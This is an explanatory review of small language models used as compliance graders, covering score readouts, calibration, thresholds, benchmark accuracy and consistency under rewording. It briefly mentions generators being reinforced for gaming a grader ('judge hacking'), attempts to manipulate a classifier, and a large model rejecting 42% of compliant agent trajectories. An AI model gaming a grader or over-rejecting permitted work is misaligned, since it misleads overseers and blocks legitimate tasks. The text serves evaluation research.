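# How reliable small language models are as graders of compliance: accuracy, calibration and gaming

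## What is a small-model grader, and what does its score mean?

A small-model grader is a small language model that reads another model's output and scores how well it meets a written standard. The standard may be a platform's content rules, a regulator's checklist, a list of points that a good answer must cover, or just the question "is this correct?". Researchers also call such a model a judge, a verifier or a guard. The model that produced the output is the generator, and the written rules are the policy. "Small" means up to about 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or the smallest commercial tier of a model family. A model of that size can run on one graphics card, sometimes the one in a laptop.

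Early language-model graders were mostly large proprietary systems such as GPT-4. They replaced automatic measures that counted the words an output shared with a reference answer and so missed the meaning. Interest in small graders began because every call to these large systems cost money.

### Reasons for using a small model

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) compare 16 small graders in *SLMJury*. They point out that the cost of a hosted grader grows with the number of outputs times the tokens (words or pieces of words) it reads and writes for each. This becomes a bottleneck past about ten thousand outputs. Training uses the most tokens, because every step can require scores on many long responses against many criteria.

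Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured grading time when they trained the same 4-billion-parameter generator on science questions with different graders. An 8-billion-parameter grader that wrote out its verdicts used 24.98 hours of grading time. A 1.7-billion-parameter grader, whose judgement they read from its internal state, used 2.33 hours. Total training time fell much less, from about 11.2 hours to 8.9, because the grading calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training loop took the same time with either grader. Both graders count as small, and the 1.7-billion-parameter one also saved time by writing no text, so size alone does not explain the roughly tenfold difference in grading time.

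Speed matters most when a grader has to act before an output takes effect. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that their 4-billion-parameter guard took 22.5 milliseconds per example, compared with 305 milliseconds for Llama-3.3-70B, a general model with nearly the same accuracy on their test.

Small graders can also keep data in-house. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) ran four graders of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on a single laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory. According to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), European data-protection law requires a formal processing agreement before personal data goes to an outside processor. This is not an outright ban, so Dussert's argument that regulated organisations are obliged to grade on their own machines looks too strong as a general claim. Local grading does remove the need for such an agreement,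 as well as the risk, mentioned by Laddha and colleagues, that a hosted model changes version without notice.

### What goes in and what comes out

In the simplest setup, the grader receives a single block of text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines this block as an instruction, then the policy, then the content. The grader returns a label and a probability that the content violates the policy.

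In an example from Wen and colleagues, a shopping agent works under rules that forbid alcohol, allow one cake and cap the total at $200. Their guard receives a rule and the list of the agent's clicks and form entries, and returns "violation" or "no_violation". The guard can detect alcohol in the basket from one line of that list, but it has to add up prices across the whole sequence to detect a total over $200.

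Designers often split a long policy into a rubric, a list of separate criteria with weights. Xie and colleagues show the grader one criterion at a time, along with the prompt and the response, and combine the answers afterwards. Dussert's framework, GOVLLM, does the same for legal criteria such as transparency and data privacy. Each criterion gets a score between 0 and 1, and the compliance score is the weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 0.81, which is high despite a near-complete failure on the last criterion. For this reason GOVLLM also sets a minimum for each criterion and excludes any generator that falls below one, whatever its total.

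Some graders also see a reference answer. For right-or-wrong questions, Laddha and colleagues give every grader the question, the correct answer (with a worked solution where one exists) and the solution under review. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives the grader only a school mathematics problem and a proposed solution, and asks for a Yes or No on whether the final answer is correct. Without a reference to compare against, a grader has to solve the problem itself or go by how plausible the solution reads. Written policies seldom come with a reference output, so accuracy figures from graders that had one probably overstate how accurate a compliance grader would be. A compliance grader can, however, check the output against the policy text.

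### Kinds of grader and their uses

A prompted general model is an ordinary chat model given grading instructions but no further training. All 16 graders in *SLMJury* are of this kind. Their main appeal is that anyone can change the grading standard by editing the prompt.

A guard model has had extra training on labelled examples of allowed and forbidden content. For compliance work, the main difference between guards is whether they take the policy as an input or have a fixed policy trained into their weights. *BabelSafe* (2026) includes both kinds: a 7-billion-parameter guard that receives a policy and lists the rules an input breaks, and a 1.5-billion-parameter guard that receives only the input and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) went furthest towards a policy-reading guard in *CoPE*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on policies that contradict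 one another. The same post could violate one policy and be permitted under another, so the model could get the labels right only by reading the rules. Their guard accepts any written policy and returns one token, 0 or 1.

Pasting a policy into a fixed-policy guard's prompt does not make it a policy grader. Wen and colleagues found that models from Meta's Llama Guard family often gave nearly every case the same label when applying written rules for web agents.

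A trained reward model is built to output a single number, which is used to train another model. Traditionally, it learns from pairs of responses labelled with the one people preferred. The distinction between reward models and other graders is loose. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "judge" for both reward models and prompted graders. The 1.7-billion-parameter grader of Xie and colleagues is a borderline case because they left the language model unchanged and trained only a small linear classifier, called a probe, on its internal activations.

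People use these graders for filtering, measurement and training, and different errors matter in each. In filtering, the grader decides which outputs get through, so each mistake either passes a bad output or blocks a good one. In measurement, people average the scores over many outputs to compare generators or track one over time. Random mistakes partly cancel in the average, but a consistent bias towards approval does not. In training, the scores change what the generator produces next, so an error that was rare at the start can become more common.

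### How to read out a score

At each step, a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Every readout uses these probabilities in some way to produce a verdict.

The simplest way to get a verdict from a grader is to let the model write a response and take the verdict from the text, such as "Yes", "Correct" or "violation". The next simplest is to ask for a number. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) includes a prompt for a value between 0 and 1 in a fixed format, and an alternative prompt that allows only one token, Yes or No.

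With the one-token prompt it is possible to ignore which word the model picked and look at how far apart the two words were:

G = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−G)), converts this gap to a number between 0 and 1. If G is 2.2, then e^2.2 is about 9, which means the model gives Yes about nine times the probability of No, and sigmoid(2.2) is about 0.90. This equals the probability of Yes divided by the combined probability of Yes and No. A G of 0 gives 0.50. A written verdict would be "Yes" whether G is 0.1 or 8. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the written verdict as a one-bit version of the underlying score that loses most of the ranking information. Calculating the gap requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold or restrict to the 20 most likely tokens.

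On a scale with more than two points, the equivalent is the expected score: multiply each possible score by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a grader puts probability 0.2 on a score of 4, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8. Then

0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 0.8 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 6.7

The most likely single score is 7. Another output, with probability 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 9, has the same most likely score but an expected score of 7.8, so the expected score separates two outputs that the written score would tie. Such ties are common. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared both readouts on pairs of general-purpose answers. When they used the most likely score, Llama-3.1-8B, scoring from 1 to 9, tied 35% of the pairs on one benchmark. Using the expected score raised its accuracy on that benchmark from 72.2% to 79.3%. Across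 all their models and settings, the expected score did better in 92 of 120 comparisons.

A probe bypasses the output tokens. Xie and colleagues read the same 1.7-billion-parameter model in three ways on science rubrics, using GPT-4o's labels as the standard. Macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives both labels equal weight, was 0.44 for written verdicts, 0.45 for the Yes/No gap and 0.84 for the probe. Only the probe had labelled training examples. Still, any measure of how well a small model grades needs to specify how its score was read.

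### Why 0.90 is not yet a probability of compliance

The 0.90 in the example is the probability that a particular model continues a particular prompt with "Yes" when the only alternative is "No". It doesn't measure how often outputs that score 0.90 comply. Measuring that requires collecting such outputs, getting true labels for them and counting how many comply. Before using any grader, Wang uses a sample of labelled solutions to correct its scores. He replaces sigmoid(G) with sigmoid(aG + b) and chooses a and b so that the scores fit the observed correctness of the sample. The 6.7 is even further from a compliance rate because it is a point on a quality scale, and dividing it by the top of the scale doesn't make it a rate.

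Raw scores also tend to cluster at the extremes. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of graders that check an agent's stored memories, the losing word was not among the 100 most likely tokens in between 84% and 99% of a Gemma model's verdicts. In an audited sample, its typical probability was about one in ten billion. Such scores all print as 1.00 or 0.00. G still distinguishes them, since 20 and 25 are different values even when their sigmoids round to the same number, but the scores were so close to binary that no tuned threshold was workable.

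Written reasoning makes this worse, because the verdict token only copies the conclusion already reached in the text. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports 279 verdicts that followed a reasoning field, and the lowest probability on the chosen verdict was 0.99998. Such a probability doesn't indicate whether the case was close.

### Threshold, error rates and AUC

To approve or reject outputs, someone has to pick a threshold, and outputs that score at or above it pass. Eight invented outputs illustrate the effects of this choice.

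| Output | Score | Truly compliant? | Verdict at threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | yes | approved |
| 2 | 0.92 | no | approved (false approval) |
| 3 | 0.90 | yes | approved |
| 4 | 0.81 | yes | approved |
| 5 | 0.74 | no | rejected |
| 6 | 0.55 | yes | rejected (false rejection) |
| 7 | 0.30 | no | rejected |
| 8 | 0.08 | no | rejected |

The false approval rate is the share of non-compliant outputs that pass, here one of four, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of compliant outputs that fail, also one of four. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 eliminates false rejections but doubles the false approval rate to 50%. If the threshold is raised to 0.95, no non-compliant outputs pass, but three of the four compliant outputs fail.

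AUC measures how well the scores rank outputs, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen compliant output scores above a randomly chosen non-compliant one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ordering. The table has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one compliant and one non-compliant output. Output 1 scores above all four non-compliant outputs, outputs 3 and 4 each score above three, and output 6 scores above two. The compliant output therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

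Wang tested mathematics graders by setting each one's threshold so that it approved 80% of correct solutions, then counting the wrong solutions that also passed. On solutions from a half-billion-parameter generator, a Qwen2.5 grader with 7 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.885 and approved 16% of the wrong solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter version had an AUC of 0.740, which sounds respectable, but it approved 45% of the wrong solutions.

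### How scores become training

Much of the evidence on training against a grader comes from group relative policy optimization, or GRPO ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the generator). For each prompt, the generator samples a group of outputs, eight in both Wang's experiments and those of Liu and colleagues, and the grader scores each one. An output's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four outputs with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so their advantages are roughly +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. The update then makes the tokens of above-average outputs more likely and those of below-average outputs less likely, within a limit on how much one step can change. The calculation uses neither a threshold nor a true label, so a non-compliant output that outscores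 the rest of its group is still reinforced. Because only differences within the group count, the generator learns nothing from a prompt if all eight outputs receive the same score. Xie and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own results. Their probes on 4- and 8-billion-parameter models agreed with the labels slightly better than their 1.7-billion-parameter probe did, but gave more scores bunched near the limit and trained worse generators.

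### Four properties to keep apart

Accuracy is agreement with the gold label, the verdict that a study treats as true. That label may come from a person, a checking program or a stronger model. Consistency is giving the same verdict when someone repeats or rewords the question. Dussert notes that a grader marking every response compliant is perfectly consistent but detects no violations.

A grader is calibrated if its scores, read as probabilities, match the observed rate of compliance. A grader can rank outputs well without being calibrated. For example, doubling every G preserves the order of the outputs, and therefore the AUC, but it raises a score of 0.90 to sigmoid(4.4), or about 0.99. At most one of those two scores can match the real rate of compliance.

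Resistance to gaming is the hardest to establish because it concerns outputs that do not yet exist when the grader is tested: those a generator will produce after training against the grader, or those someone will select for their high scores. Results on a fixed test set are therefore weak evidence of it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned graders that reasoned in text performed about as well on such a set as those that did not, but the two kinds had very different effects on the generators trained against them.

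## How often does a small grader reach the right verdict?

The best small graders are right about 90% of the time when they can compare an output with a known correct answer. When graders of similar size judge compliance with written policies, their accuracy ranges from near chance to just over 90%, depending on the model, its training and the rules.

### Accuracy with an answer key

The broadest evidence comes from *SLMJury*, in which Laddha and colleagues tested 16 graders of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two models, one much stronger than the other, answered questions from eight public datasets covering mathematics, school science and general reasoning. Each grader received a solution with the reference answer and returned "correct" or "incorrect". A program produced the gold labels by comparing final answers with the reference. Each grader made 64,824 judgments under each of two reply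 limits, 10 tokens (enough for a one-word verdict) and 8,192 tokens (enough to reason first).

| Grader | Parameters | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14B | 89.55% | 87.17% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 89.51% | 87.93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 88.96% | 87.43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 88.22% | 87.61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 87.56% | 87.81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 86.79% | 83.70% |
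| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 84.11% | 85.96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 77.45% | 86.62% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 67.92% | 76.37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 43.15% | 65.53% |

Size matters a lot at the bottom of this table but very little at the top. Phi-4-mini trails Phi-4 by 1.3 points with about a quarter of the parameters. The model family matters too. With one-word verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen2.5-7B scored 97.5% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but 55.4% on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

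No grader got above 80% on HellaSwag. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the common sense that the dataset demands, but the graders were given the right answer. Six strong graders from two families all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% when they could reason at length. Errors in the gold labels would produce the same clustering. The labelling program marks a solution wrong whenever it cannot find a final answer, so a grader that accepts a correct answer in an unusual format is counted as wrong. Laddha and colleagues expect such mislabelling in only a small fraction of problems. If it is more common on HellaSwag, 89.55% understates how well the best graders match answers to a key.

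High accuracy can also mean little when most solutions are correct. On GSM8K, the two generators were right 95.45% and 82.49% of the time, so a grader that approved every solution would score about 89%. Qwen3-0.6B scored barely better, at 89.2% with one-word verdicts, while Qwen3-14B scored 98.9%.

For the three most accurate graders, false approvals made up 60–65% of errors, or six or seven of every 100 judgments. Assuming a fifth of all the solutions were wrong, these graders would have approved about a third of the wrong ones.

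### Longer reasoning, panels and debate

Thirteen of the 16 graders could work under both length limits, one allowing only a one-word verdict and the other leaving room to reason. Eight of the 13 did better with a one-word verdict on mathematics, and eight did better with room to reason on general reasoning. With room to reason, Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on a dataset about what a pronoun refers to, but Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school arithmetic problems. Its errors on GSM-Plus were concentrated on solutions with partly sound working and a wrong final answer, because its own reasoning followed the working and repeated its mistakes.

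The evidence that reasoning hurts grading on mathematics comes mostly from GSM-Plus. With reasoning, Phi-4 and the three largest Qwen3 models lost between 4.4 and 6.7 points on it, but at most 2.4 on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The one-word prompt also told the grader to look only at the final answer, so some of the difference may come from that instruction rather than from the length of the response. A policy grader usually has no final answer to check, which makes its work more like the general-reasoning tasks, though Laddha and colleagues did not test this.

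Combining graders barely helped. The best panel of three, deciding by majority vote, reached 89.61%, only 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone. A vote corrects errors only when the members make different ones, and the top graders shared most of theirs. (Faulty gold labels would have the same effect.)

Debate among three graders was less accurate than the strongest of them working alone in all seven configurations at the standard length limit. The graders gave verdicts, read one another's arguments and revised their own for up to five rounds. The most accurate debate, among three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.04%, against 87.81% for a single copy. When those three copies disagreed at the start, a wrong argument swayed the grader with the right verdict in 35–40% of cases.

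Grading instructions can reduce accuracy more than any of the factors above. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% when a system prompt told it to be lenient and give partial credit, because it began to accept wrong answers with plausible working. The same prompt changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 0.1 points.

### Scoring quality instead of correctness

Laddha and colleagues also had the 16 graders score 1,600 article summaries and 80 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. They used Spearman correlation to measure agreement with reference scores. It is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

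On the conversations, Phi-4 fell from first place to ninth, with a correlation of 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, a related model trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57. Laddha and colleagues conclude that right-or-wrong grading and quality scoring draw on different abilities. This seems only half supported. The reference scores for the conversations came from two much larger models, and there were only 80 questions. On the summaries, which human experts scored, Phi-4 came first again with 0.52, and accuracy on right-or-wrong questions predicted agreement with the experts well. The results show more clearly that even the best correlations were moderate, so a grader that checks answers reliably may still be mediocre at scoring quality.

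### Accuracy on written policies

Wen and colleagues tested graders that had to read a policy, which none of those graders did. They built their benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, from 733 recorded sessions of an AI agent operating websites, and turned each session into a list of actions called a trajectory. GPT-4o drafted rules such as "do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step", and the researchers kept 2,195 of them. They paired rules with trajectories to make 59,997 cases, 42.4% of them violations. A 120-billion-parameter model that imitated human annotators labeled most of the cases, and people reviewed the uncertain ones.

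The paper's own grader, PolicyGuard-4B, is a Qwen3 model trained on most of these cases. The other graders in this comparison were given only a prompt.

| Grader | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | 90.5% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 4B | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | unpublished | 89.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12B | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4B | 69.0% |
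| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 66.5% |
| Approving everything | – | 57.6% |

Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 21 points, to the level of models many times its size. Gemma-3-12B reached that level without this training, so a small model doesn't always need it.

The order of the top five means little, because about 10% of the test labels are open to dispute, which is close to the best graders' error rate. When people relabelled 287 of the cases, they agreed with the original labels 89.8% of the time. PolicyGuard-4B was also trained on labels made by the same process as the test labels, so part of its gain may come from learning the labelling model's habits. Its training did carry over to new kinds of website. When Wen and colleagues trained it on four kinds of site and tested it on a fifth, accuracy averaged 90.8%, compared with 93.3% on the kinds it had trained on.

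Missed violations made up 90.3% of PolicyGuard-4B's errors. If violations were as common in the test set as in the whole benchmark, it approved roughly 19% of violations and rejected about 1.5% of compliant trajectories. These rates are estimates because the published error count implies an accuracy slightly above 90.1%. Typical misses involved rules that forbid scrolling under certain conditions, clicks on a text box mistaken for typing, and missing final confirmations. Error rates were a little higher on trajectories of more than nine steps.

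Wen and colleagues then let the grader block a web agent's actions before they took effect. It stopped 72% of the violating actions, and the share of tasks the agent completed within the rules rose from 10.2% to 16.3%.

### One policy, four models

Park, Kim and Shim (2026) tested how well models read a data protection policy in *PolicyGuard*, an unrelated system with a similar name. Their classifier checks a programmer's message before it reaches a coding assistant and is meant to block it if it contains passwords, personal data, confidential business information or an attempt to manipulate the classifier. It grades human writing rather than a generator's output. All four models received the same 106-line policy file and the same 927 invented messages, 368 of which they should have blocked.

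| Model | Parameters | False approval rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20B | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 8B | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | unpublished | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 35.9% | 14.7% |

gpt-oss-safeguard, which clearly performed best, is an open model that OpenAI released for applying written policies. It comes in versions of 20 and 120 billion parameters, according to *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), so even the smaller version is above the 14-billion-parameter cutoff. Two of the data-protection study's three authors work at OpenAI, and they used this model as their main classifier, so the policy's wording may suit it best. The two models with 8 billion parameters differ far more from each other than Ministral does from Claude Haiku. Park and colleagues say in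 their abstract that the policy carries over to all four models, with 86.4–96.5% of sensitive messages blocked, but that range leaves out Llama's 64.1%.

Accuracy depended heavily on the policy text. When the 20-billion-parameter model had only a one-line instruction to allow, block or review, it let through 39.9% of the messages it should have stopped. Rewriting the full policy from ordinary prose into JSON, a structured data format, raised false approvals to 7.3% and lowered false rejections to 1.3%. Those rates imply about 34 errors with JSON and 30 with prose. Park and colleagues report a much wider gap, with accuracies of 90.7% for JSON and 96.8% for prose, so their claim that prose is clearly better needs some caution.

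With the full prose policy, the grader misjudged messages whose surface wording was misleading. The 13 violations it missed included indirect references such as "use the prod key from vault" and business data without a confidentiality marking. The 17 messages it wrongly blocked included ordinary questions about how to replace access keys.

### Trained small graders against large models

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained graders of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters to read a policy of up to 100 rules and an agent's trajectory, then list the rules the agent broke. It tested them on its own test set, AdaptiveSafety, and on DynaBench, an existing test that came with a different family of graders, DynaGuard. About half the cases in each test are violations, so a grader that always gives the same verdict would score about 50%.

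| Grader | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| AdaGuard-0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 72.1% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Each family of trained graders did well on the test its own developers made and worse on the other. AdaGuard-0.6B did no better than guessing on DynaBench. GPT-5.2, a large model without special training, beat every small grader on DynaBench but lost to all three AdaGuard models on AdaptiveSafety. A small grader that beats GPT-5.2 on one collection of policies may therefore lose to it on another.

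GPT-5.2 was also stricter than AdaGuard-8B on AdaptiveSafety. It approved 6% of the violations, compared with 18% for AdaGuard-8B, but it rejected 42% of the compliant trajectories, compared with 3%. An organisation that mainly fears missed violations might prefer GPT-5.2 despite its lower accuracy.

*More Human, More Efficient* (Wang and Lee, 2026) supports the same conclusion as the AdaptiveSafety scores, but with weaker evidence. Wang and Lee trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to score answers about the Singapore prison service on six criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with human scorers and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained model reached 0.58 and the best prompted GPT model reached 0.25. However, the dataset had only 97 questions, and Wang and Lee made reworded copies of their examples before splitting them into training and test sets.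 Copies of the same example could therefore have ended up in both sets, which would inflate the trained model's score.

### Why a policy is harder than an answer key

Grading against a policy is more involved than grading against an answer key, which mostly means finding the final answer and comparing it. The grader has to work out which rules apply, what they mean in this case and whether an exception overrides them, and then find the evidence in the output. *LPG* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each case comes with an average of 13.8 rules and as many as 91, most of them irrelevant.

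Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, measured the effect of interpretation by making the same policies harder in stages. In one example, a chatbot advises a user on reusing a named person's social-media posts. A basic rule requires it to say that this is not legal advice. An exception suspends that rule when the user is under deadline pressure, and instead requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers have approved it. A grader that checks each rule separately would report the wrong violation.

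GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, named the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3% when the rules had exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the policies in invented terms. An exact match is a much harsher test than a single verdict, so these figures are not directly comparable with 90% accuracy on single verdicts. If a grader judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 20 right in only 54% of cases. The fall from 54.0% to 12.9% is better evidence of the difficulty than either figure alone.

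Graders also apply standards they learned in training. *SingGuard* (2026) includes cases in which the policy forbids something normally considered safe. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged 38.0% of them correctly, and a 32-billion-parameter version 40.6%, so more parameters barely helped. Some of the errors reflect general leniency, because the 8-billion-parameter model caught only 52.4% of violations even when the policy matched the usual view. The further drop of about 14 points when the policy was stricter suggests that the model did not fully apply its policy. A company with unusually strict rules can therefore expect more false approvals than a standard safety test would suggest.

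We don't yet know how much accuracy a given grader loses without a reference answer. Laddha and colleagues call grading without one a distinct and harder task, and leave it for future work.

### Comparisons that do not hold

Phi-4's 89.55% and PolicyGuard-4B's 90.1% come from different tasks, with different shares of bad outputs and different sources of gold labels, so the similar scores don't show that policies are as easy to grade as arithmetic. The scores above also can't be used to rank PolicyGuard-4B against AdaGuard-4B, since none of these tests included both graders.

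Format requirements can distort results even within a single study. On AdaptiveSafety, 103 of Gemini's 1,000 replies broke the required format, and Feng and colleagues counted each as an error. The resulting error rate is a fair measure of the system as deployed, but a poor measure of how well the model understands the rules. Comparisons are safest when they use the same cases, policy text and labels, and report false approval and false rejection rates separately.

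### What 90% accuracy means when violations are rare

Most of these tests contain 40–50% violations. Real traffic may contain far fewer, and this changes what an accuracy figure is worth.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs violate the policy and that a grader is right 90% of the time on both violations and compliant outputs. It catches 45 of the 50 violations and approves the other 5. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 compliant outputs, so about two thirds of its 140 flags are false alarms. Of the 860 outputs it approves, 5 are violations. Filtering therefore reduces the share of violations from 5% of all outputs to 0.6% of approved outputs, even though the grader's overall accuracy of 90% is lower than the 95% it would get by approving everything.

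The same calculation with error rates from the tests above gives very different workloads, assuming those rates stay the same on the new mix of outputs. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the graders, except for AdaGuard-8B and GPT-5.2, which judged the same cases.

| Grader | Violations caught (of 50) | Compliant outputs flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy |
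|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right on each class | 45 | 95 | 32% | 90% |
| PolicyGuard-4B (estimated) | 40 | 15 | 73% | 98% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 41 | 30 | 57% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 395 | 11% | 60% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | – | 95% |

If people review every flagged output, they have about 440 to read with GPT-5.2, which misses 3 violations, and about 70 with AdaGuard-8B, which misses 9. The better choice depends on how serious a missed violation is compared with an hour of review, not on accuracy alone.

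## Does it give the same verdict when asked again or asked differently?

Many small graders almost always give the same verdict when they receive the same prompt twice, but they change a substantial share of their verdicts when someone rewords the instruction or reorders the questions. Most accuracy figures come from a single prompt, so they don't measure how much accuracy depends on the prompt's wording.

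### Self-agreement and chance

Self-agreement measures a grader's consistency. It is the share of outputs that the grader gives the same verdict when it judges them twice, with either the same prompt or a reworded one.

A grader can score high on this just by approving nearly everything. Suppose a grader checks 100 outputs twice and approves 90 each time. It approves 84 of them both times, rejects 4 both times and changes its verdict on 12, so its self-agreement is 88%. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with 90% approvals would already agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

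kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the grader had approved half the outputs each time, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. The low kappa in the first case reflects a real problem, because the grader later approved 6 of the 10 outputs it had rejected the first time.

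### Asking again

Language models normally pick each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token. Identical prompts should then give identical verdicts, but they don't always, partly because some hosting services return different results for the same request. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 graders of many sizes, 24 of them at temperature 0. Self-agreement on identical prompts ranged from 63% to 100%, depending on the grader and the task.

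The software used to call the model also affects how consistent its ratings are. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly to rate how well summaries hold together, it repeated 99.8% of its ratings. It repeated 68.4% when they used an agent program that sent the summaries in batches of fifty and offered no temperature setting.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small graders score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found much lower consistency on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, where a Qwen 3 model gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Both papers tested grading of general answer quality rather than compliance. The second is also weaker evidence about small graders,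 because the Qwen 3 family includes models well above 14 billion parameters.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to score 200 items per task ten times, to measure how much random variation remains in the mean scores. The 95% confidence intervals for the means were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

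### Why repetition doesn't remove bias

Asking an inconsistent grader several times and averaging its verdicts reduces noise, the part of the error that varies from call to call, but leaves bias, the part that stays the same.

Suppose every score equals the true score plus a bias of 1.5, plus random noise with an average of 0 and a variance of 4. The average of n calls then has an error of 1.5 + e, where e is the average noise. Squaring gives 2.25 + 3e + e². The middle term is zero on average, and if the calls are independent, e² averages 4/n. The mean squared error is therefore

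2.25 + 4/n

| Calls averaged | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 3.25 |
| 16 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2.29 |

Making more calls can't bring the error below 2.25. The gain from repeated calls is even smaller if they aren't independent, and there is no gain if the grader returns the same score every time.

Majority voting can make errors more likely. If a grader approves a particular non-compliant output in 70% of calls, a majority vote over 11 independent calls approves it about 92% of the time.

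Tiwari's graders were very consistent but strongly biased. Compared with the average of nine human raters, LLaMA-3-8B scored answers 23.04 points too high and Qwen2.5-7B 9.54 points too high. Their scores for the same answer typically varied by less than half a point between runs, so more runs could hardly have improved accuracy. Subtracting the average bias would correct the overall level of the scores but not the order of the answers, which also matched the human scores poorly, with a correlation of 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. All the answers came from a very weak generator with 124 million parameters, so correlations might be higher on a more varied set.

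### Changing the wording

Bellibatlu and colleagues separated the effect of wording from random variation. They gave each grader every item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with another that asked for the same decision. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each followed by a request for a one-word answer. They measured the effect of rewording as the grader's agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its agreement across the two wordings.

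The table shows results for three graders of up to 14 billion parameters and for Claude Haiku, the smallest tier of its family. The graders answered yes or no on factuality and rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

| Grader | Factuality, same prompt | Factuality, reworded | Coherence, same prompt | Coherence, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.8% | 88.4% | 100% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 85.2% | 72.8% | 56.0% |
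| Qwen3-14B | 93.0% | 88.8% | 78.0% | 57.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 100% | 95.6% | 99.8% | 79.2% |

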